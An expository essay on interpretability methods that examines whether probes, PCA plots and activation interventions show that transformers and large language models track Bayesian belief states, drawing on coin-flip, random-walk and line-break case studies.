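Much of the evidence for belief states consists only of a plot of principal components or a probe that fits well. Both describe the activations without showing how the network uses them. Gibson and colleagues tested how their Markov-chain networks recognised a source by moving task vectors from one sequence to another and measuring how the forecasts changed.

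Suppose that a probe recovers the fraction of heads from a coin-flip network. A researcher might draw any of these conclusions:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The fraction can be read from the activations | A probe that works on new sequences, and much better than on an untrained network |
| The network uses the fraction | Changing the fraction inside the activations changes the forecast by the right amount |
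| The network computes its forecast by way of the fraction | Changing only what one connection carries has the effect that the fraction predicts |

An experimenter can calculate how much an edit should change the forecast. After 7 heads in 10 flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 0.667. If the experimenter edits the activation so that the probe reads 0.3 instead of 0.7, with the position unchanged, the forecast should fall to 4/12, or 0.333. A change of the wrong size is poor evidence that the model uses the value the probe measures, because almost any large edit will disturb the forecast.

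### What PCA leaves out

PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, which need not match their effect on the output. For example, an activation might have two entries that vary independently. The first is 10 or −10, and the readout ignores it. The second is 1 or −1, and the readout turns it into a forecast of 0.7 or 0.3 for heads. The first principal component then accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance but has no effect on the forecast. Setting the second entry to zero removes only about 1 per cent of the variance but makes every forecast 0.5. If the original forecasts matched the true probabilities, this raises the average loss from 0.881 bits to 1 bit.

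The ranking also depends on scale. Without layer normalisation, one could multiply the second entry by 100 and divide the readout's weight on it by 100. Every forecast would stay the same, but the second entry would now have 99 per cent of the variance.

Smooth curves in a PCA plot need similar caution. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, where each step is independent of the previous ones and has an average of zero. If the walk has many steps and far more dimensions than steps, component $k$ explains a share of the variance equal to

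$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first three principal components of a high-dimensional random walk explain 61, 15 and 7 per cent of its variance. After $t$ of $n$ steps, the walk's position along component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$. The position along the first component moves steadily from one end to the other while the position along the second goes out and comes back, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely. A process with no goal can therefore produce a clean curve with three quarters of the variance in two components.

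Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein were concerned with plots of a network's weights during training, but activations along a sequence can mislead in a similar way. When token $x_{n+1}$ arrives, a running average $m_n$ becomes

$$m_{n+1}=m_n+\frac{x_{n+1}-m_n}{n+1},$$

so each token moves it less than the one before. If the tokens have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, the average moves by 0.71 between positions 1 and 2, by 0.11 between positions 9 and 10, and by 0.01 between positions 99 and 100. Even attention will therefore trace an increasingly smooth path through any sequence, whether or not a later layer reads the average.

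The exact shares of variance for a random walk do not apply to coin flips, because a coin has only two value vectors and all their averages lie on one line. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also show that the variance spreads more evenly over the components when a strong pull keeps returning the walk to its centre. Still, a curve and a few dominant components are weak evidence unless theory predicts their particular form. The Mess3 fractal is better evidence because its gaps and smaller copies follow from the source, and a random walk would not produce them.

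### What an untrained network already contains

A probe can succeed on an untrained network. Random weights usually give different inputs different activations, and attention starts out spread almost evenly across positions. A linear probe can therefore read the approximate fraction of flips that were heads from the first attention layer of an untrained coin-flip network. Finding the empirical bias in a trained network is not by itself evidence that training taught the network to track it.

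Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, use a measure that takes this into account. It gives the share of the possible improvement that training supplied:

$$\frac{R^2_{\text{trained}}-R^2_{\text{untrained}}}{1-R^2_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

For the mixture of two Mess3 sources, Ray and colleagues found that training raised $R^2$ from 0.45 to about 0.985, which is 97 per cent of the possible improvement. If the untrained network had reached 0.95, the same final result would be only 70 per cent of the possible improvement.

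Random weights also add structure. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained transformers 2,000 sequences of random tokens. In one network, one token was the top prediction 58.5 times as often as in a random baseline, because the final activations of different sequences pointed in nearly the same direction, which depended on the random seed. The feed-forward layers cause this alignment by treating positive and negative inputs differently, and attention strengthens it by averaging.

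The size of the effect depends on the architecture. In two networks of the same size, the favourite token was the top prediction for 2.6 to 6.75 per cent of sequences with a GPT-2 design, but for less than 0.1 per cent with a LLaMA-2 design. Li and colleagues found that the biases persist through training, clearly enough to identify a trained model's initial seed. PCA subtracts the average activation, which removes a direction that all activations share equally. But the contraction differs between positions, so part of it could still appear as a leading component and look like a learned position axis.

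A network trained on different data can serve as another baseline. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a network trained on text with a planted latent variable that had eight states. A control network trained only on ordinary text could still predict the current state better than chance, because ordinary text also contains the same features. But a linear probe for the full belief state did poorly on this control. Testing only for the most likely state would have made the two networks look more alike than they were.

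### A good fit in one direction only

A probe can recover a quantity perfectly even if that quantity explains little of the variation in the activations. In the invented example from the first section, the probe recovered heads minus tails exactly, but predicting the activations from heads minus tails would explain only 6 per cent of their variation. Fitting in both directions shows whether a quantity is present and how much of the variation it explains, although neither fit shows that the network uses it.

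*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) applies this approach to random walks that must reach a fixed endpoint on a square grid after 20 steps. The best forecast depends on the walker's position $(x,y)$ and the number of steps $t$ taken so far. A linear probe recovered $x/t$, $y/t$ and $\log t$ from the activations immediately after attention, and these values together are enough to predict the rest of the walk. The activations near the output instead matched a summary that gives only the next step's probabilities.

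A linear probe for the second summary, the log-probabilities of the next token, succeeds almost automatically at the last layer. The readout is linear, so in any such network the predicted log-probabilities are a linear function of the final activation, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. The probe's success therefore mainly confirms that the network predicts well.

In the same study, recurrent networks trained on the same walks reached the same optimal loss as the transformers. They had to track the same position, but they did not separate it into a distinct stage as the transformers did. How a network arranges the information a task requires depends partly on its architecture.

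### Good forecasts without linear beliefs

A failed linear probe is also inconclusive, because a network can hold information in a form that no linear map can read. Csordás, Potts and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence stored the token at each position with a particular order of magnitude instead of a direction (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*).

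Decimal numbers illustrate why this makes a linear probe fail. If a network stored the digits 3, 1 and 2 as the single number 0.312, that number would contain all three digits exactly. But over all three-digit sequences, a linear probe would recover the first digit with an $R^2$ of 0.99 and the last with an $R^2$ of 0.0001, because the last digit cycles from 0 to 9 each time the number rises by 0.01.

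Shai and colleagues cite another example, a transformer for Random-Random-XOR that predicts perfectly without arranging the belief states linearly. Rick Goldstein set its weights by hand at a research hackathon in June 2024. Good prediction therefore does not require a linear arrangement, and another training method or architecture might produce a different arrangement.

The XOR rule itself shows how this can happen. Suppose that an activation stores the two random bits as separate entries. The third bit is 0 after 00 and 11, and 1 after 01 and 10. No weighted sum of the two entries distinguishes these cases, and the best linear fit is one half for all of them, with an $R^2$ of zero. A feed-forward layer could still calculate the third bit correctly just before the readout. (Goldstein's network may work differently.)

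Sometimes an optimal predictor does not need the belief state at a given position. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves this with a source that produces either ACA or BCB, each with probability one half. The second token is always C, so the network can predict it from the same vector after A as after B, even though the third token will differ. To predict the third token, the network can use the first. In a transformer, the distinction missing from that vector would still be present at the same position in the earliest layer, where the embeddings of A and B differ.

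This is a good reason to join the activations from all layers, as Shai and colleagues did for Random-Random-XOR. However, no component of the network receives the joined vector as input. A successful probe on it shows that the information exists somewhere among the layers, but it doesn't show that the belief state is available in this form in any single layer's input.

### A coin that no longer matters

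One small transformer kept the result of a coin flip that affected later tokens for a while, even after the result had stopped affecting the best prediction. The 2026 forum post that reported this also tested directly whether the network used the result.

The experimenter found the coin's direction by subtracting the average activation for one result from the average for the other. Removing the part of each activation along this direction had no effect on accuracy once the coin no longer mattered, but sharply raised the loss while it still did. This rise in loss is essential to the interpretation because it shows that the method could damage the forecasts when the information was in use.

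Narrowing the residual stream did not by itself make the network drop the obsolete result. The experimenter's explanation is that attention can retrieve the result from the original tokens at every position, so a narrow stream does not truly limit memory. In a harder version with six-stage sequences, many coins became obsolete in turn, and narrower networks lost information about the older coins first.

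This is a single forum study of toy networks, and it tested removing only one direction at a time. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that if a probe can read a quantity somewhere in a network, the quantity must be useful there.

### Readable, but not passed on

A quantity may be relevant to the answer and easy to read, yet play no part in the connection where a researcher expects it. Darade and Thorat tested this with an arithmetic task, for which the steps of a correct calculation are known. Each prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from zero at the right. The answer is

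$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N=500$, $B=8$ and $D=1$, the steps are to divide 500 by 8, round 62.5 down to 62, and take the remainder when 62 is divided by 8, which is 6. Three ten-layer transformers with different random seeds correctly answered an average of 99.83 per cent of questions about combinations of $N$ and $B$ that were not in their training data.

Linear probes suggested that the networks followed these steps. At the token that gives $D$, the probes recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Late in the network, at the positions that produce the output, they recovered the answer with an $R^2$ of 0.94. A linear fit from the three input numbers alone reached only 0.25, 0.50 and 0.33 for the same three quantities. But the probes also recovered the intermediate quantities well from untrained networks, in some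 cases almost as well as from trained ones.

Preventing the output positions from attending to the $D$ token in every layer reduced accuracy to 32 per cent. The connection therefore mattered, but the result did not show what information it carried. Blocking attention can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal operation.

In a more specific test, Darade and Thorat left the connection open and replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the $D$ token. They took the replacements from a second prompt that differed in one number. If the connection carried the quotient, changing any of the three numbers should have changed the answer. In the example, the second prompt's answer is 5 if $N$ is 300 instead of 500, and 7 if $D$ is 2 instead of 1.

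| Number that differs in the second prompt | Original answer | Second prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions were reading which digit to report from that token, but nothing about the quotient that the probe had found there. A search for the most important attention connections gave a similar result. A network restricted to about a fifth of the possible connections still answered 93.4 per cent of questions correctly, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached its output mostly by separate routes.

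Darade and Thorat's result rules out one account, in which the network calculates the quotient at the $D$ token and then sends it to the output. They do not conclude that the networks never calculate the quotient. The output positions could calculate it after receiving the three numbers, and the experiments do not break that final stage into steps.

The evidence for belief states has the same gap, because Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses those states for Bayesian updating. Their checks on the probe make it very likely that training produced the linear arrangement, but they cannot show which later components use it.

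### Checks for a study of coin flips

Researchers looking for the fan of positions and counts in a coin-flip transformer could run all these tests. They should first calculate the expected shape and each component's share of the variance for their own test sequences, because a different mix of coins can change which component comes first. They should then repeat the analysis on the untrained architecture with several random seeds. The empirical bias will probably be easy to read even from an untrained network, so a more informative target is the forecast from Laplace's rule, measured across many positions before the last layer.

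A random split of the data puts nearly identical cases in both the training and test sets, because sequences such as HHT and THH have the same position and count. Holding out whole pairs of position and count would test whether the probe works for values it has not seen. Reporting how well position and count predict the activation, as well as the reverse, would show how much of the activation they explain. If the linear probe fails, a nonlinear probe could help explain why.

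The study would then have to intervene. Changing the represented fraction or position should move the forecast as Laplace's rule predicts, and an equally large change in a random direction should move it much less. To test what the first attention layer supplies, the experimenter could run the model on a sequence with one head in one flip, but replace that layer's output with its output from a sequence of ten heads in ten flips. The fraction of heads is 1 in both sequences. If attention supplies only the fraction, the forecast should stay at 2/3. If it also supplies the number of flips, for example through the start token's share of the attention, the forecast should rise towards 11/12.

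## Do large language models show the same structure?

Large language models learn from human text, and nobody can write down the process that generates it. To compare these models with small networks, researchers either prompt them with the output of a simple process, such as a list of coin flips, or pick a quantity that a model must track to predict ordinary text. Some studies examine only the model's predictions, while others look for the expected shapes in its activations.

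### Coin flips in a prompt

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested open models from 2023 and 2024, including Gemma-2-2B, Phi-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. They also tested versions further trained to follow instructions. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from each model's output and rescaled them to add up to one.

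Before being shown any flips, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails, on average over 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Stating the coin's bias in the prompt barely helped. The original versions generally still gave heads a probability of about 0.6 to 0.8, whatever percentage the prompt stated. The instruction-trained versions did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0 or 100 per cent.

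Actual flips in the prompt had more effect, with three enough to bring the forecasts clearly closer to the true bias, although the match was still imperfect after 100. Larger models did not forecast better. In the Pythia family (2023), which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model's forecasts were mostly further from the true bias than those of the smaller models.

For a network trained only on coin flips, the prior is the distribution of biases that the experimenter chose. A pretrained language model's training data includes coins in stories, textbooks and invented examples. Its best prediction after "it landed on" is therefore whatever people usually write next, which may not match how real coins behave.

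The first forecast shows the mean of this prior but not its strength. A forecast of 0.7 could come from a prior equivalent to 7 imaginary heads and 3 imaginary tails, or from one equivalent to only 0.7 and 0.3. After 3 heads in 10 real flips, the first prior gives a forecast of 0.50 and the second gives 0.34. Measuring the strength of a model's prior therefore requires tracking how quickly its forecasts change as it sees more flips.

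### How quickly old flips fade

Gupta and colleagues did this with sequences of 100 flips in which the true bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They compared the models' forecasts with a rule that keeps counts of heads and tails. At each flip, the rule multiplies both counts by a factor $\gamma$ and then adds 1 to the count for the new result. If both counts start at 1 and $\gamma=1$, this is Laplace's rule. If $\gamma$ is less than 1, older flips count for less and the sum of the counts levels off at $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is in effect the number of recent flips that the rule uses.

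| Model | Best-fitting $\gamma$ | Flips remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.911 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.881 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.878 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.690 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.491 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.466 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE | 0.327 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.309 | 1.4 |

Ten flips after the change, Laplace's rule would still give heads an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.39 using the value of $\gamma$ for Llama-3.1-8B.

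Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their errors come from poor priors. The fitted values support this only in part. Some forgetting makes sense when the coin can change, but a single change in 100 flips does not justify a memory of two flips. With a constant bias of 0.7, forecasts made with the value fitted to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would keep varying with a standard deviation of about 0.28, however long the sequence. The small transformer that Feder and Urbanke trained on coins, by contrast, matched Laplace's rule almost exactly.

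A more recent test, *BayesBench* (2026), presents flips one at a time in a chat. In one format, the final message also gives the total heads and tails. Those totals are the sufficient statistic, so this format tests whether a model can turn counts into a forecast without having to count.

### Random flips or a pattern?

A pretrained model's predictions also have to allow for the possibility that a list of flips may not come from a coin. After HTTHTTHTT, a network trained only on coin flips would give heads a probability of about one third at every step. A person would notice the pattern and expect another H.

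*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) examined OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models using only their outputs. Given a few coin flips from a repeating pattern, the models continued with random-looking sequences. After enough repetitions, they switched sharply to continuing the pattern. When asked whether a sequence came from a random process, GPT-3.5 changed just as abruptly from a confident yes to a confident no.

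Bigelow and colleagues take the sharp change as a sign that the model selects one explanation at a time instead of averaging over several. However, averaging can also produce a steep rise. Suppose that an observer initially gives one particular pattern a probability of 1 in 1,000 and otherwise expects a fair coin. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour:

| Flips that fit | Probability of the pattern | Forecast for its next flip |
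|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

An observer that averages over explanations moves from a forecast of 0.5 to 1 through intermediate values such as 0.75, while one that selects a single explanation jumps straight from 0.5 to 1.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Some of the clearest evidence from activations concerns position within a line of text. Many documents have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts them well has to detect when a line is full. For example, if a line has 42 characters, the limit is 50 and the next word needs 10, the next token should be a line break. None of these numbers appears in the input. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, predicts these line breaks.

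They averaged the activations after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components explained 95 per cent of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve in those six dimensions. A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. That result alone might have suggested that the model stores the count along a straight line.

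The curve makes it easier to compare two counts. In a simplified version, each count $c$ is a point on a circle, $(\cos\omega c,\ \sin\omega c)$, and the line width $k$ is another. An attention head can rotate the first point by a fixed angle $\omega\varepsilon$ before taking the dot product, which gives

$$\cos\bigl(\omega(k-c-\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

Within one turn of the circle, the dot product is largest when $c=k-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=5$, the head responds most strongly at 45 characters when the width is 50, and at 75 when the width is 80. If each count were a single number, the dot product would just be the two numbers multiplied together, so it would grow with the count and have no peak near the end of the line.

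Gurnee and colleagues found heads that perform this kind of rotation on the real curve. Near the end of a line, these heads attend to the previous line break, where the model stores the line width. Several heads use different offsets, so together they distinguish distances that one head would confuse. In later layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary largely separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't.

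The model estimates the character count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average token length of about four characters, and correcting for unusually long or short tokens. The relevant heads attend to the last line break for the first few tokens after it, then spread their attention over the recent text. The line break therefore plays a similar role to the start token in small networks.

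Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's six dimensions greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the activation's position on the curve with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The mechanism also led to a predictable mistake. In records of code changes, "@@" marks a place where the count of a line's length may need to restart. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the last line break, and the model became much less likely to predict a line break at the right place. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

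### A map of words that exist only in the prompt

Claude could have learned from its training data how to count characters. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) looked for structure that a model could learn only from the prompt. They placed 16 common, unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and took a random walk, moving at each step to a word directly above, below or beside the current one. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, only the resulting list of words.

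At each point in the list, they averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 words and applied PCA to the averages. As the list grew, the first two components came to resemble the grid. They measured this with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the average activations of words that are neighbours on the grid. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions improved rapidly, which they took as evidence that the model first learns the grid and then uses it to predict.

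The new structure appeared even when it conflicted with what the model had already learned. When Park and colleagues placed the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the first two components still showed the usual order, while the third and fourth showed the new ring.

A critique published in 2026 offers a simpler explanation. An induction head could predict valid next words without a map, because every word that followed the current one earlier in the list is its neighbour on the grid. The map-like picture could arise because some heads copy information from the previous word, which is also always a neighbour in a random walk. Averaging each word's activations over many occurrences then mixes them with those of its neighbours.

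An example with ten words arranged in a ring shows how strong this effect can be. The words start with orthogonal vectors of equal length, so the vectors themselves have no ring structure. Adding the average of its two neighbours' original vectors to each word's vector raises the cosine similarity to 0.67 between neighbours and 0.17 between words two steps apart, while it stays at zero for words further apart. Plotted on their first two principal components, the new vectors form a perfect ring, and these components explain 60 per cent of the variance.

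The critique also tested this explanation by disabling heads in the same Llama model. Disabling the strongest induction heads made the model's predictions much worse but left the grid visible, so the grid is not enough to produce good predictions. Disabling the heads that copy from the previous word removed both the grid and the good predictions. It is still puzzling that the grid becomes clear only much later in the list, since these copying heads work from the start.

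Park and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but their original paper has two relevant results. First, they compared the model with two simple copying rules, one that succeeds once a word has appeared in the list and one that requires two appearances. Neither matched the model's learning curve. This rules out perfect copying after one or two appearances, but a real induction head may copy reliably only after more. Second, changing the activations along the main components affected the model's accuracy. This is weak evidence for a map, because those components also help to identify the current word, and an induction head depends on that too.

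A better test is a task that requires a map. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo-2-13B, all released in 2024 or 2025. After a random walk, the prompt gave pairs of words as examples of a rule such as "go two squares down". On the four-by-four grid, the models applied the one-step and two-step rules correctly only about 40 per cent of the time. For one-step rules, guessing any neighbour seen in the walk would be correct about 30 per cent of the time.

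When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so those models could learn the rules from examples. The walk had produced grid-like activations, but they were less grid-like when the same words appeared in the examples of the rule. Lepori and colleagues also tested closed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and found that they did better but were still unreliable.

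### Beliefs about a list of numbers

In the experiment most similar to the coin-flip ones, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026, *The Shape of Beliefs*) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a 2024 model, lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution.

In a PCA, the activations followed one smooth curve as the mean of the distribution changed and another as its spread changed. Linear probes could tell nine means apart with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 worked less well on higher means, and no single direction represented the mean over the whole range. By contrast, a single attention head can place the fraction of heads in a series of coin flips along a straight line.

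In another test, the source's mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The forecast's centre moved quickly to the new value. Its spread grew, then took about 300 more numbers to return to normal, which fits an observer who is unsure for a while how the source has changed.

Sarfati and colleagues then tried to shift the centre of a forecast from 300 to 500. Moving the activation in a straight line towards the average activation for 700 shifted the centre but made the forecast much too wide. Moving it along the curve kept the spread close to its original value. They made these edits in the last layer, so the result shows how the readout responds to the curve but not how earlier layers construct it.

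### Looking for a direction of uncertainty

In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for patterns from their wind-tunnel experiments in nine language models released between 2023 and 2024. In the small networks, the last layer's value vectors lay mostly along one direction, ordered by the entropy of the forecast. In the large models, the result depended on the model and the prompts. The first two components explained 51 per cent of the variance on mixed prompts and 74 per cent on mathematical ones for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 61 and 64 per cent for Phi-2.

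Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that mathematical prompts also have more similar wording, which could reduce the variation by itself. Their figures for Pythia-410M are also inconsistent. They report that the first component explains 80 per cent of the variance on mixed prompts in one part of the paper, but 12 to 25 per cent in another.

They also built a task with a known Bayesian answer. Each prompt contained up to eight words labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new word. They compared the entropy of the model's forecast with a calculated entropy, and checked whether the first principal component followed the calculated value:

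| Model | Average entropy error | Size of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 bits | 0.79 |
| Phi-2 | 0.31 bits | about 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36 bits | about 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.44 bits | about 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.59 bits | 0.03 |

The correlations are substantial in four of the models, but the errors are large given that a choice between two labels has at most 1 bit of entropy. The wind-tunnel transformers had errors of less than 0.1 bits on the pairing task. DeepSeek-V2-Lite computes its keys and values from a compressed summary of the activation, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute its poor result to this compression. The model also sends different tokens through different feed-forward networks, which could also explain the result.

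As a control, they shuffled the labels among the words, and the movement along the component largely disappeared. They say that shuffling removes all the evidence, but the answer in their formula depends only on how many labels are positive, which shuffling doesn't change. The control does rule out an effect of prompt length. It also suggests that the component tracks how well the labels fit the words, which is not the quantity in the formula.

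Agarwal and colleagues got a clearer result when they removed the uncertainty direction from five layers of Pythia-410M at once. The direction's correlation with the entropy of the model's prediction fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the accuracy of the model's uncertainty changed by less than 1 per cent. They conclude that the direction reflects the calculation but is not needed for it. The correlation was weak to begin with, so the model may have represented its uncertainty mainly in other directions.

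### A known latent variable in realistic text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* uses text that falls between artificial sources and real text. Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 model, generated about 102 million tokens while the experimenter pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the latent state. At each token it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. The experimenter could calculate how each direction changed the probability of every token, and so knew the exact belief state throughout.

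A new transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from the text alone. A linear probe recovered the belief state from its activations with an $R^2$ of 0.49, and the state it rated most likely was correct 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew all the probabilities.

Much of this success came from recognising the eight directions in the recent text. A control network was trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven states, so it could not learn the ring, but it still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the original text. The two networks performed equally well before the first change of state in each document, when knowing the ring cannot help. The difference of 0.08 in $R^2$ is therefore the best evidence that the first network had learned how the state moves.

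The experiment also had the problem that the critique identified in the grid of words. When the experimenter averaged the activations for each state, the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. But activations just after a change still contained traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbour. When the averages used only text from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the first two components.

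A more specific test still found the ring, although the first picture of it had not been good evidence. Among all 2,520 possible orders of eight states on a ring, the true order fit these cleaner averages best and explained 38 per cent of their variance. In the control networks, the true order ranked near the middle.

### Obstacles to a full comparison

For ordinary text, no one can calculate the belief states to fit a probe to, so Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that language models compute true Bayesian beliefs about natural language. A researcher can fit a probe to one variable, such as the language or topic of a document. A good fit would show that the model tracks this variable, but it would provide little evidence about the rest of the belief state.

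The complete belief state would also be too large to store directly. Llama-3.2-1B has a width of 2,048, and joint beliefs about just 11 yes-or-no variables take up $2^{11}-1=2{,}047$ dimensions. A twelfth variable would raise this to 4,095, and text surely depends on far more than 12. A factored representation would need only one dimension per variable, but it would omit how variables such as a document's topic, author and style depend on one another. Which correlations a model leaves out would depend on how much each one reduces the loss, and nobody can calculate that for text either.

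Finally, the theory describes an optimal predictor, and nobody knows how far a language model is from the optimal loss for human text. If a probe fails on a language model, the model may need more training, it may store the belief nonlinearly, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong latent variable. Instruction training also complicates the comparison, because it changes the model for purposes other than predicting text. In the coin-flip tests, it shortened the memory of Llama-3.1-8B from about eight flips to two and lengthened that of Mistral-7B from three to eleven.
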